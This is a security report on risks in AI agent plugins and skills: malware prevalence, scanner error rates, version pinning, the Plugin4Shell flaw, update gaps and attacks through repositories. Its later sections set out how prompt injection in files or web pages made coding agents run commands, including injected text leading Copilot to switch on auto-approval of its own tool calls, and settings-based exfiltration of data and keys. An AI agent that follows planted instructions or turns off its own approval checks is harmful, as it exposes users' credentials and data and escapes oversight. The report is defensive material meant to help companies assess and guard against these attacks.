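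Some of the variation comes from differences in dates and samples, and some from duplicate listings. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills, 193 remained, and they could confirm only 148 of those as malicious. Duplicates belong in an estimate of how likely a user is to encounter a malicious skill, but not in a count of the different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

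### What surveys of skills and tool servers measured

Surveys of other marketplaces give very different rates. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined skills from two marketplaces by analysing their files and running them in tests. For public tool servers, the best evidence concerns flaws rather than malice. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) ran live tests on servers open to the internet, and *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) checked an automated analyser's findings by hand.

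| Survey | Sample | Method | Vulnerable | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | All 2,857 ClawHub skills | Audit, with each finding validated by a researcher | Not counted | Not counted | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ClawHub skills | Scanner, then manual review of some flagged skills | 17.7% read outside content that could carry an injection | 534 (13.4%) with a critical finding | 76 (1.9%), a minimum |
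| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two other registries | Pattern search, test runs, two human reviewers | Not counted | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | About 6,300 listings | File analysis and test runs | Not comparable | 132 (2.1%) | 206 (3.3%) |
| Padilla | 414 public tool servers | Live tests in July 2026 | 68 reportable flaws | Not counted | Not counted |
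| *Agent Smith in Action* | 100 tool servers drawn from 14,273 | Automated analysis, then manual checks | 124 confirmed flaws | Not counted | Not counted |

Koi and Snyk examined the same marketplace in the same week, yet Koi reported more than four times as many malicious skills. Snyk's researchers said they hadn't had time to review everything their scanner flagged, so the 76 malicious skills they reported are a minimum. The most repeated figure, Snyk's 13.4%, is the share of skills with at least one critical alert from the scanner, though people often cite it as the share that are malicious.

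The largest survey's count of 157 malicious skills may be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 again and confirmed 95, which would lower the rate to about 0.1%. They reclassified the rest as benign, risky or suspicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues took the registries' removal of all 157 as support for their labels, but a cautious registry might remove any skill that security researchers report. The count could also be too low because the survey could not detect attacks that didn't run during the 60-second test.

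The share of skills counted as dangerous depends heavily on the definition. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier study found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, while *Beyond Maliciousness* reports that about one in twenty of the same skills showed likely malicious intent. Using the first figure as the share of malicious skills would overstate that share about fivefold.

The tool-server figures count flaws, and one server can have several, so they don't give the percentage of servers with a flaw. Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers didn't use OAuth, though some of these may use another kind of login or offer only public information. The 687 tools on confirmed servers that could run shell commands without access controls are more worrying. The sample also changes quickly, as 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within the three days between measurements.

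### How often scanners are wrong

Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough independent test, trying six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The ranges in the table show how results changed with the language model behind the scanner (Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-5.4). Newer models may do better.

| Scanner | How it works | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
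| ClawHub's own scanner | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and a model | 88.1% to 95.1% | 16.6% to 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules and a model | 68.7% to 94.2% | 7.0% to 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | An agent | 79.8% to 87.5% | 7.3% to 13.6% |
| skill-vetter | An agent following a skill | 92.4% to 94.6% | 6.3% to 30.8% |

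Fixed rules fail mostly because they don't detect the attack, especially when an attacker writes it as prose. In 64% to 90% of their misses, scanners that use a model detected the harmful content but rated it too low to block the skill or dismissed it on review. An assessor should read the individual findings even when the report ends with a pass. Access to credentials or local settings was the most common source of false alarms, accounting for 36% of the findings the researchers examined.

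A scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran the model-based scanners three times on skills collected from public registries. In one of these collections, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of the skills and skillspector on 57%, although their overall scores barely changed. One scan by either tool is therefore weak evidence about a particular skill. With most of the tested models, a scan cost less than two cents, so it makes sense to run several.

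Scanners do better in their developers' own tests. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones. Its developer generated the benign skills for the test, and the paper says that skills from real installations would be a harder test. On a random sample in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), SkillFortify caught 55% of malicious skills and flagged 42% of benign ones. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives Tencent's scanner an F1 score above 0.98 with the strongest models on Tencent's benchmark. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Yang and colleagues measured 0.86 to 0.90, using a stricter version of F1 and different models.

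Independent tests also disagree about how often a scanner flags benign skills. Cisco's scanner, run with a model, flagged about 17% of them in tests by Yang and colleagues, 54% in *SkillSentry*, and 40 of 60 in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which used a much smaller model. A company can estimate its own rate by running the scanner on skills it has already reviewed by hand.

Xiong and Zhang studied the three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed in June 2026. The scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two people then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and judged which ones deserved human attention. The scanner that uses a language model flagged 61% of the skills that did, VirusTotal flagged 25%, and the scanner that uses fixed rules flagged 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved attention.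 The reviewers looked for any significant concern, not just malware, so these percentages aren't malware detection rates. They also apply to a small pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could verify.

Scanners that examine only a tool server's list of tools can also miss tampering. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's tool-server scanner in offline mode. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. It missed reworded instructions and couldn't detect changes to the server's code. A scanner that judges tools by their descriptions may also flag a legitimate tool merely for being powerful, as *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found.

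Scanners that read source code can still be inaccurate. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), manual checks confirmed 56% of a scanner's findings about tool servers. The rate was only 17% to 24% for problems that depend on how the program later uses a value, such as whether text reaches a shell. Reviewers need to check these findings with the same source-to-sink tracing they use on applications.

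### Why most flagged skills may be harmless

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a company considers 1,000 skills, of which 10 are malicious, and that its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The scanner catches 9 of the 10 malicious skills. It also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. About 59 skills are flagged in total, so a flagged skill has about a 15% chance of being malicious. One of the 941 or so skills that pass is malicious.

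If a share *p* of skills is malicious, and the scanner flags a share *r* of the malicious skills and a share *f* of the others, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table keeps the same assumed scanner and changes only *p*, using survey rates for the other two rows.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Flagged out of 1,000 | Malicious among those flagged | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
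|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16%, as in the largest survey | About 51 | 1 or 2 | 3% |
| 1%, assumed | About 59 | 9 | 15% |
| 11.9%, as in Koi's first audit | About 151 | About 107 | 71% |

The same warning is therefore much more likely to be correct on a marketplace under attack than in a well-kept company collection. A higher catch rate doesn't help much if false alarms rise with it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 caught 95.1% of malicious skills but also flagged 17.8% of benign ones. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

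Real marketplaces may produce even more flags than Yang and colleagues' own test, which left out the risky and suspicious skills that are common in a marketplace. In the reports they collected on more than 84,000 ClawHub skills, skillspector advised against installing 45.8%. People will soon ignore a tool that warns against nearly half of all skills, so someone has to sort the flags before users see them.

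Combining scanners doesn't remove the trade-off. In the study by Xiong and Zhang, 24,148 skills were flagged by at least one of ClawHub's three scanners, but only 446 were flagged by all three. A company that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would lose many useful ones, while blocking only those flagged by all three would let most threats through.

In the worked example, passing the scan reduces the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to about 0.1%. That estimate is reasonable for attackers who publish the same crude skill hundreds of times, but too optimistic for an attacker who targets a particular company, because many of these scanners are public and the attacker can rewrite a skill until it passes.

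### What marketplaces check

ClawHub now runs its own rules and scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent. The marketplace skills.sh displays audits from Snyk and two other companies. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on skills.rest or SkillsMP, the two registries in the 98,380-skill survey. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files.

Whether a marketplace warning should rule out a skill depends on the reason for the warning and what the agent can access. Snyk's *anthropic-docs* (2026), an audit on skills.sh, labels a documentation skill "Warn" because it describes tools that read public web pages, which could contain prompt injections. The audit doesn't report any malicious behavior by the skill. A company might accept this risk for an agent with no access to private data but refuse it for one that can read customer records.

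Anthropic offers organisations on its Enterprise plan a scan that checks third-party skills and plugins, including any hooks that come with a plugin, when somebody uploads or edits them. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, "pass" means the scan found no sign of malice, "warn" means it couldn't fully verify the package, and "fail" blocks the package unless someone with the right permission allows it. The scan has been on by default since October 2026 for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting.

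Anthropic's scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills uploaded through its API, or packages that the organisation already had when it turned scanning on. It also doesn't run for customers with certain privacy settings, including some healthcare configurations. Anthropic tells customers that passing the scan doesn't guarantee safety or replace a manual review.

### What a written assessment contains

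A defensible assessment lets another person see what the assessor examined, repeat the important checks and understand why the company accepted the remaining risk. For the analyst's order-summary skill, an invented example might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Package | Publisher, link to the source, version 1.4.2, checksums of all four files |
| Purpose | Summarise order spreadsheets for the sales team |
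| What can run | One Python script; no hooks, tool servers or downloads |
| What the model reads | SKILL.md and two reference files, all read in full |
| Access | Reads one chosen spreadsheet and writes one summary; needs no network or credentials |
| Test | Ten runs with and ten without the skill, using the company's agent and model, with fake keys present; no unexplained activity |
| Scanner results | Three runs with the scanner's version noted; one flag for "local file access", which the task requires |
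| Not established | Behaviour on other models, after longer delays or with spreadsheets that contain hidden instructions |
| Decision | Approved for the sales team only, with network access blocked |
| Responsibility | Names of the requester and the separate reviewer, with the date |
| New review | Before any update, change of model or request for more access |

The entry under "Not established" should name specific gaps, because a general disclaimer gives the next reviewer nothing to test. A gap can also justify a restriction. The assessor here couldn't rule out a delayed attempt to send data out, so the approval blocks network access, which the skill doesn't need. If a skill does need the network, the company can allow only the addresses required for its task. If it also needs access to valuable data and the assessor can't explain part of its behaviour, refusing it usually takes less work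 than continuing to investigate.

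## Keeping a plugin the same after it has been approved

The company has approved version 1.4.2 of the order-summary skill and recorded the checksums of its four files. If the agent installs version 1.4.3 overnight, the analyst starts the next day with code that nobody at the company has read. That code runs with whatever access the company gave the old version.

### How new code gets behind an old approval

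An approved plugin usually changes through an ordinary update. Red Hat (2026) warned that anyone who reruns the installation of a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the default branch (the project's main line of code) at that moment. A malicious commit left there reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Users approve the installation once, without separately approving the scripts and tool servers that the plugin calls.

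A project's maintainers can also change. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker became a maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and then added code to steal cryptocurrency. A company that watched for new maintainers might have looked at that release more closely. This precaution would have helped less with XZ Utils, a compression library on many Linux systems, because the maintainer who added a backdoor had first spent about two years earning trust.

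It is hard to tell how often attackers take over skills. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* mentions 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that were "hijacked out from under their maintainers" through the repositories behind them. AIR attributes these figures to its earlier SkillJacking research, but doesn't explain how it counted the agents or make clear who hijacked the skills. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, says AIR itself reached the skills through repositories it took over. If so, the 925 figure counts skills that an attacker could have hijacked, not real attacks.

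Tools that run on another company's computers are the hardest to keep unchanged. The operator can replace the code between calls without changing a file on the analyst's laptop, so the analyst has nothing to compare with the approved version. The tool's name and description may stay the same.

One update can also reach more agents than it used to. Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard published in August, lets developers build one plugin for every compatible agent, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). This saves them from maintaining duplicates, but a malicious release could affect users of different agents.

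### What a pin fixes in place

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version. Most plugins come from Git repositories, which store a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit records all the project's files at one moment, and Git identifies it by a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from its contents and history. If anyone changes a file, the new commit gets a different hash.

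Branches and tags are weaker because they are only names that point to a commit. A branch moves whenever a developer adds a commit. Docs.rs' *pinner 0.0.13*, the documentation for a pinning tool, warns that an attacker with access to the repository can move a tag such as `v2` to a malicious commit, even though the tag looks permanent.

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where to fetch each plugin, and an entry can pin a plugin to the commit a reviewer examined by including that commit's hash. NewReleases' *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* lists this option as new in a test release of Copilot's command-line agent. The pin should hold even if the publisher moves the branch or rewrites the project's history.

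Pinning a plugin covers only the files in its repository. If a pinned plugin starts its tool server with `npx` and names a package without a version, the newest release of that package may run each time. Such packages and their dependencies need exact versions too.

### How Plugin4Shell got around the pin

On 17 September 2026, three researchers at AIR Security disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all failed to verify their pins. To install a plugin, an agent copied the repository and ran Git's checkout command on the pinned hash, which puts that version's files in the working folder. The command also accepts branch names. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a branch can have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash, and that Git checks out the branch when a name fits both.

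The owner of a repository could therefore name a branch after the approved commit, put different code on it and make it the default. The agent installed that code and reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit, then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's temporary name for whatever it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Gemini CLI checked out that branch instead.

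An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its author or by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over the project. GitHub refuses branch names that look like commit hashes, so the main attack required a plugin hosted on Bitbucket or a self-hosted Git server. GitHub's rule didn't protect Gemini CLI users, because `FETCH_HEAD` doesn't look like a hash.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click", which is fair for a plugin that someone has already installed, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could publish a clean plugin, release a harmless update, wait for the marketplace to pin the new commit, and then create the misleading branch. The next automatic update would bring in the malicious code.

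Marketplaces couldn't fix the flaw because the agent turns the hash into files on the user's machine. They could have accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would have excluded hosts that the agents officially support and left Gemini CLI exposed. The fix belongs in the agent and, according to Constantin, takes one line. After the checkout, the agent uses Git to read the full hash of the commit now in the folder and stops unless it matches the pin. It should do this before loading the plugin because a hook or tool server may start as soon as the plugin loads.

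Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | First fixed version | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for such a check |
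| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the product and would not patch it |

Most people who use Claude Code or Codex will have had the fix for months. Codex had reached 0.169.1 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). For Copilot, the only response from GitHub that Sakis found was that the platform blocks branch names made of 40 hexadecimal characters. That protects plugins hosted on GitHub, so Copilot users should install plugins only from there until a fix appears. People still using Gemini CLI should move to another agent. A company with its own Git server can check whether the server allows these names by trying to create a branch with one.

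AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. An attack would have worked only on people with a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled, on a suitable host, which must be a much smaller group. Sakis, relying on The Register, knew of no real attack as of 21 September. The flaw had no CVE number in September, as was true of the Marimo terminal flaw at first, so scanners could miss it.

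### The tool update gap

An agent that verifies its pins installs exactly the version it should, but it may still give a new version the permissions that a user granted to the old one. In a November study, Kan and colleagues call this the tool update gap. A tool may go through a security check when someone first installs it, but later updates take effect without a new check. In the seven agent frameworks they tested, granted permissions could persist when the executable code behind a tool changed. The versions of Claude Code and Codex they used were recent enough to include the Plugin4Shell fixes.

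For the main experiment, the researchers wrote a tool that tidied text in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The first version did only that. The second kept the same name, description, inputs and results, but also did one of three things the user hadn't requested. It sent a file of fake credentials to a test server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a research note. Each of the seven frameworks loaded the update in its usual way, then ran 100 tasks for each attack, making 2,100 tasks in all.

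The hidden action succeeded in 100.0% of tasks, after rounding, and the user received the correct text in 99.6%. The paper's overall rates are slightly lower, at 97.6% and 95.9%. The credential theft succeeded 96.4% of the time on average across three models, including the one from the main experiment. Some tests with a tool for spreadsheet data failed because the model passed it badly formatted input, so the tool stopped before doing its job or carrying out the attack.

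The researchers compared this with an update that changed only the tool's description, adding instructions for the model to make a second, harmful call. These are averages over the three attacks:

| Framework and version | Attack in the tool's code | Attack in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | 100% | 9% |
| Codex CLI 0.159.3 | 100% | 13% |
| Claude Code 2.1.284 | 99.7% | 73% |
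| DeepSeek Harness 0.2.0-rc.2 | 99.7% | 13% |
| OpenCode 1.18.34 | 100% | 0% |
| Pi 0.86.1 | 100% | 19% |
| Goose 1.45.0 | 100% | 13% |

All seven frameworks ran the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, so the high figure for Claude Code doesn't measure how Anthropic's models behave. The researchers suggest that each framework's own prompts affect whether the model treats added instructions as part of its task. Results for the attack in the code barely varied because the model only had to call the tool as usual, and the tool's code then carried out the attack.

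The success rate of nearly 100% is less surprising given that the researchers controlled the update, let it through, and ran it in a process that already had the access it needed. When a framework asked for approval of a call, the test software approved it. A real user would probably have done the same, because the request was to tidy some text and included no sign that the code had changed.

The experiment shows why an attacker would wait for an update. Kan and colleagues had added an AI code review before first use, which the frameworks don't do by default. In all 105 rounds where they submitted the malicious code at that point, the review kept it from running. The same code got in as an update because updates weren't reviewed.

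### Can a check on each update catch the attack?

Kan and colleagues also tried three existing kinds of defense on the updates themselves. One measured how much a file had changed and blocked large changes. When set to stop all three attacks, it also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate updates, including every one that added a feature. It stopped only one attack when set to allow all 40. The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger because an attacker needs very little code to steal a file.

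Reviewing the code with a language model worked much better, as long as the model could read it. The reviewer rejected 98.3% of malicious updates in plain Python. After the researchers scrambled the code with PyArmor, a commercial tool that developers use to protect their programs, the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks.

They also ran two skill scanners that Yang and colleagues had studied or others had benchmarked. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every scrambled one, whether malicious or legitimate. SkillSpector did the reverse, so neither separated the malicious updates from the harmless ones. The test included only three malicious packages, but a company could reasonably adopt SkillSpector's rule and refuse plugins whose code a reviewer can't read, though it would lose some legitimate commercial plugins.

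The third defense ran each update in isolation and monitored its behaviour. It raised an alarm in all 30 tests of malicious updates and in none of the 30 tests of benign ones, even when the code was scrambled. The researchers then wrote an update that detected the test environment from the way it numbered user accounts. This update did nothing harmful in all ten runs inside that environment, but attacked in all ten runs outside it.

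These audits took 113 seconds on average and cost about 0.7 cents in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for a code review. At those rates, a company with 50 plugin updates a week would spend about an hour and a half of computer time and 35 cents to audit each one once. Kan and colleagues consider wider coverage costly, and testing more inputs and environments would multiply these figures, but the staff time spent investigating alarms is likely to remain the larger expense.

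The study recommends tying approval to the exact code that someone reviewed, although the researchers didn't build such a system or measure its cost. The agent would calculate a hash of the tool's code and all its dependencies. If the hash changed, the approval would lapse and the new code couldn't run until someone reviewed it. Digital signatures would help catch updates that someone had substituted for the publisher's own in transit.

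A publisher who turns malicious can still sign an update, and comparing hashes can show that a tool has changed but not whether the change is harmful. Kan and colleagues therefore also want the operating system and network to block anything outside the tool's declared function. In their experiment, a text-tidying tool without access to the network or other files would have failed at all three attacks.

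### Choosing an update policy

A company that freezes its plugins exchanges one risk for another, because old versions contain publicly known flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported in November that two critical flaws affected every Langflow release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and that only 1.13.0 fixed them. Any of the affected releases would have been unsafe to pin, however carefully a company had assessed it.

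| Policy | Risk from a malicious update | Risk from a missed security fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | High, since new code runs before anyone examines it | Low | Little work until something goes wrong |
| Pinned versions with scheduled review | Lower, if reviewers recognise the attack | Lasts until the next review, unless someone follows advisories | Regular reviewing |
| Content hash that cancels approval on any change | Lower, and it also catches changes made outside the normal update process | Lasts until someone approves the fix | Tools stop working while they wait for review |
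| Internal mirror | Lower, since the publisher can't send code directly to users | Lasts until the company copies the fix | A server and people to run it |

The agent itself, unlike its plugins, should update automatically. A large vendor's agent already has the user's trust and access, and it needs frequent repairs. Daniel Vaughan's *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026) discusses twelve security fixes to Codex in seven weeks, including one for a flaw that let a downloaded repository run code. Release notes, such as those for Claude Code 2.1.179, are an unreliable guide to which updates matter. A company can also set a minimum version below which the agent may not run.

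Third-party plugins deserve more caution because there are many publishers and some are unknown. The order-summary skill reads one spreadsheet and has no network access, so an outsider has few ways to exploit an old flaw in it. A malicious update could do more harm than a late fix, so pinning is clearly the better choice. But a monthly review would be far too late for an internet-facing server such as Langflow, since attackers found the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its advisory. Such software needs someone to follow its advisories and a way to approve a security fix the same day, if necessary by reading only the changed lines and finishing the assessment later.

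For most plugins, a pinned version and a content hash work well together. The pin determines which version the agent fetches, and the hash shows whether the files on the machine are still the approved ones. Reviewers can look at ordinary updates once a month. Other users may discover a malicious release during that delay, though this won't help against an attack aimed at one company.

A mirror suits larger organisations. The company copies approved plugins to its own server and blocks installation from anywhere else. The copies also remain available if the publisher deletes the originals. The company should copy only the approved commit of each plugin, because a mirror that automatically copies every branch could import the misleading branch used in a Plugin4Shell attack.

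None of these measures work for a tool that runs on someone else's server. The company can save the list of tools with their descriptions and suspend the connection when the list changes, but the attack that Kan and colleagues tested did not change the descriptions. Approving a remote tool means trusting its operator, so the tool should receive only data that the company would be willing to give that operator directly. If that isn't acceptable, the company can ask for a version to run on its own machines.

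### Changes that should trigger reassessment

Some changes don't need a full assessment. If one file differs, the reviewer can start with the changed lines and then repeat the test run. In each case below, the old approval should not apply until someone has done the checks.

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| Any file in the package has a different checksum | The changed lines, and whether the publisher announced them |
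| A dependency or downloaded component has a new version | Its exact version, origin and installation scripts |
| The owner, maintainers or repository address have changed | Who controls the project now, and every release since the change |
| A tool's name, description or arguments have changed | The complete text that the model will receive |
| The plugin has new hooks, commands or tool servers | What each one runs, and when |
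| The plugin asks for more files, credentials or network addresses | Whether the task requires them |
| Readable code has become scrambled or compiled | Whether the publisher will supply the source; if not, refuse the update |
| A remote tool has a new operator, address or list of tools | The operator's identity, and the data it receives |
| The company changes the agent or model, or installs the plugin in another agent | The test run, and whether the new agent verifies its pins |
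| Someone reports a flaw in the plugin or a break-in at its publisher | Whether the approved version is affected, and what it could have reached |
| A remote tool reaches its review date with no visible change | Whether the company still needs it, and with how much access |

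## Opening untrusted repositories and web pages with a coding agent

A company that reviews every plugin may still run strangers' commands, because its developers open projects that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the analyst with the failed import finds a public repository (a shared project folder with its history) that contains a script for repairing order files. The analyst copies the repository to the laptop and starts a coding agent in the folder. The agent can run shell commands and can usually access all the keys and passwords that the analyst can.

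The project's configuration files may name a command that the agent's software runs automatically, without involving the model, so a more careful model gives no protection. Other files may contain prompt injection, which is text that persuades the model to request a command. In that case the software can still refuse the request or ask the analyst first. A reviewer can check the configuration by reading a few known files, but injected text could be anywhere in the project or on a web page the agent opens while it works.

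### Project settings that run commands

Coding agents let a project include its own settings so that everyone on a team works the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads them from `.claude/settings.json`. Anyone who can add files to the repository can change these settings, and reviewers tend to check them less carefully than code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report by the security company Check Point, describes three ways to abuse them.

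The researchers began with a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder and mentioned that it might execute files "with your permission". Because Claude Code asked before running other shell commands, they accepted, expecting another prompt before the hook ran, but the calculator opened immediately.

Anthropic made the warning clearer, so the researchers looked for a way to run a command before the user could answer it. The settings file could also approve the project's tool servers in advance. With that setting, Claude Code immediately started the programs listed in the project's `.mcp.json` file, and the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered warning.

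The researchers' last test changed the web address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code contacted the new address before the user had answered its prompt, and every request contained the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer. An attacker could use a stolen key to run up a bill and to reach files that a team shares through Anthropic's service. The service doesn't let customers download files they have uploaded, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

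| Setting in the repository | When it took effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| A hook that runs a command | After the user trusted the folder, with no further question | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Advance approval of tool servers, CVE-2025-59536 | Before the user could read the question | No tool server starts before approval, September 2025 |
| A new address for model requests, CVE-2026-21852 | Before the user answered the question | No requests until the user accepts, December 2025 |

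The last flaw affected versions before 2.0.65, according to HackerNoon (2026). Any copy of Claude Code recent enough to have the Plugin4Shell fix therefore has all three fixes too. But these fixes only make the software wait for the user's informed answer, so someone who trusts a malicious folder can still run its hooks.

### What a trust prompt can decide

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a feature called Workspace Trust that lets users choose whether to trust a folder. Until they trust it, the editor stays in Restricted Mode, which turns off or limits features that could run the folder's code. This protects users only if the editor applies the restrictions everywhere.

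Digital Matters' *One Link Can Bypass VS Code Workspace Trust* (2026) describes a gap that the security company Remedio disclosed in September. A README could contain a link that ran one of the editor's own commands. If a user Ctrl-clicked the link in the source editor, VS Code silently installed an unsigned extension from a local file, while the folder stayed in Restricted Mode. Intruder's *CVE-2026-81376* (2026) lists another VS Code flaw published that month, with a severity of 9.6, that let an untrusted repository bypass the editor's security checks. Microsoft fixed this second flaw in version 1.136.2.

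Even a flawless Restricted Mode would make developers choose between its protection and working on the project they opened. In *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Zorz (2026) quotes Gal Weizman of Forever Security as saying that refusing trust makes a project unusable in an AI tool, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Weizman concluded that the prompt gives users "zero protection". His conclusion is about right for developers who want an agent to run the code, but too strong for those who only want to read it.

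A trusted folder can also become dangerous later. The software usually remembers the user's answer, so the next update to the project can bring new settings without a new prompt. Trent reports that malware of the Shai-Hulud family plants startup hooks in Claude Code settings and automatic tasks in VS Code settings. The malware then runs again when a session starts or someone opens the folder, even if the user has removed the infected package that brought it in.

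Trent also describes an intrusion at a software company that the security firm Mandiant reported in September. The attacker hijacked an active coding-assistant session, and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. After someone installed it, the attacker collected access tokens and released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. After an incident like that, internal repositories need the same inspection as unfamiliar external ones.

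### From a planted sentence to a command in GitHub Copilot

In CVE-2025-53773, planted text could switch off the approval step that was supposed to stop it. The independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw, which affected the agent in GitHub Copilot, and demonstrated it in VS Code. An attack went like this:

1. A developer asks Copilot to work on a source file, an issue (a bug report or request on GitHub) or a web page that contains an attacker's instructions.
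2. The model follows them and requests a change to the project's settings file. Copilot could write to files in the project folder without asking, and it saved the change to disk at once.
3. The change turns on an experimental setting that approves every tool call automatically.
4. The model requests a shell command, which now runs without any question.

A coding agent that can freely edit project files can rewrite its own permissions if its settings are stored in the project. Free editing is otherwise reasonable if the developer reviews the edits afterwards, and keeping settings in the project is convenient for teams. Microsoft released a fix for this weakness in August 2025, but Windsurf's agent later had much the same problem with its tool-server configuration. Anyone judging a coding agent should check which files it can change without approval, and whether any of them control the agent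 itself.

Rehberger published the finding during a month of daily reports on AI tools. By the middle of the month, the reports covered ten products or product groups, including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Jules (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). All were vulnerable to prompt injection.

An agent can also cause harm that a check on shell commands would not catch, because the editor around it reacts to changes in files. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* describes an attack that starts with hidden instructions in a README, a rule file or a file name. The agent collects sensitive data and includes it in an outside web address. It then writes a data file that gives that address as the location of its schema (a description of the file's format). VS Code, JetBrains editors and Zed all fetched the schema automatically, which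 sent the sensitive data to the attacker.

### How often agents obey planted text

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 314 attack texts in the kind of outside material developers bring into their projects, such as rule files, and measured how often Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran the malicious commands. The texts covered 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The highest success rate in the study was 84%. Both products have since moved to newer models.

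The more recent tool-description attacks by Kan and colleagues had success rates ranging from 0% in OpenCode to 73% in Claude Code with the same model, so a rate measured in one agent is a poor guide to the rate in another. A tool description also appears in a different part of the prompt from a README, so these figures don't show how often attacks through repository files would succeed.

Neither study shows how likely a given repository is to take over a given agent. A low measured success rate may only mean that the test attacks were weak, and a real attacker would keep rewording theirs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defenses rely on the model's judgement. Such defenses can make successful attacks rarer, but a user with valuable credentials on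 the machine needs a defense that still works when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### OpenCode's login flaw and its quiet fix

Coding agents also connect to browsers and local services, and flaws in those connections can cause a command to run even if the model makes no mistakes. In October 2026, Pillar Security disclosed such a flaw in OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent.

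When a user connects OpenCode to a remote tool server that requires a login, the server supplies the login page's address, and OpenCode opens it in the browser. On Windows, a library passed this address to PowerShell, a command shell, without quoting it properly, so PowerShell could run part of the address as a command. mcp-remote had nearly the same flaw the year before. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, gives the affected versions as 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, on Windows and on the Linux environment that runs inside it. Pillar rated the severity at 9.8.

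Version 1.18.33, released on 28 September, checks what kind of address the server supplied. Pillar's researchers said this check couldn't stop the attack, because an ordinary HTTPS address can contain a hidden command. The important change in the same release was an updated library that quotes the address correctly. The researchers advise developers to pass the address directly to the program that opens it, without using a shell.

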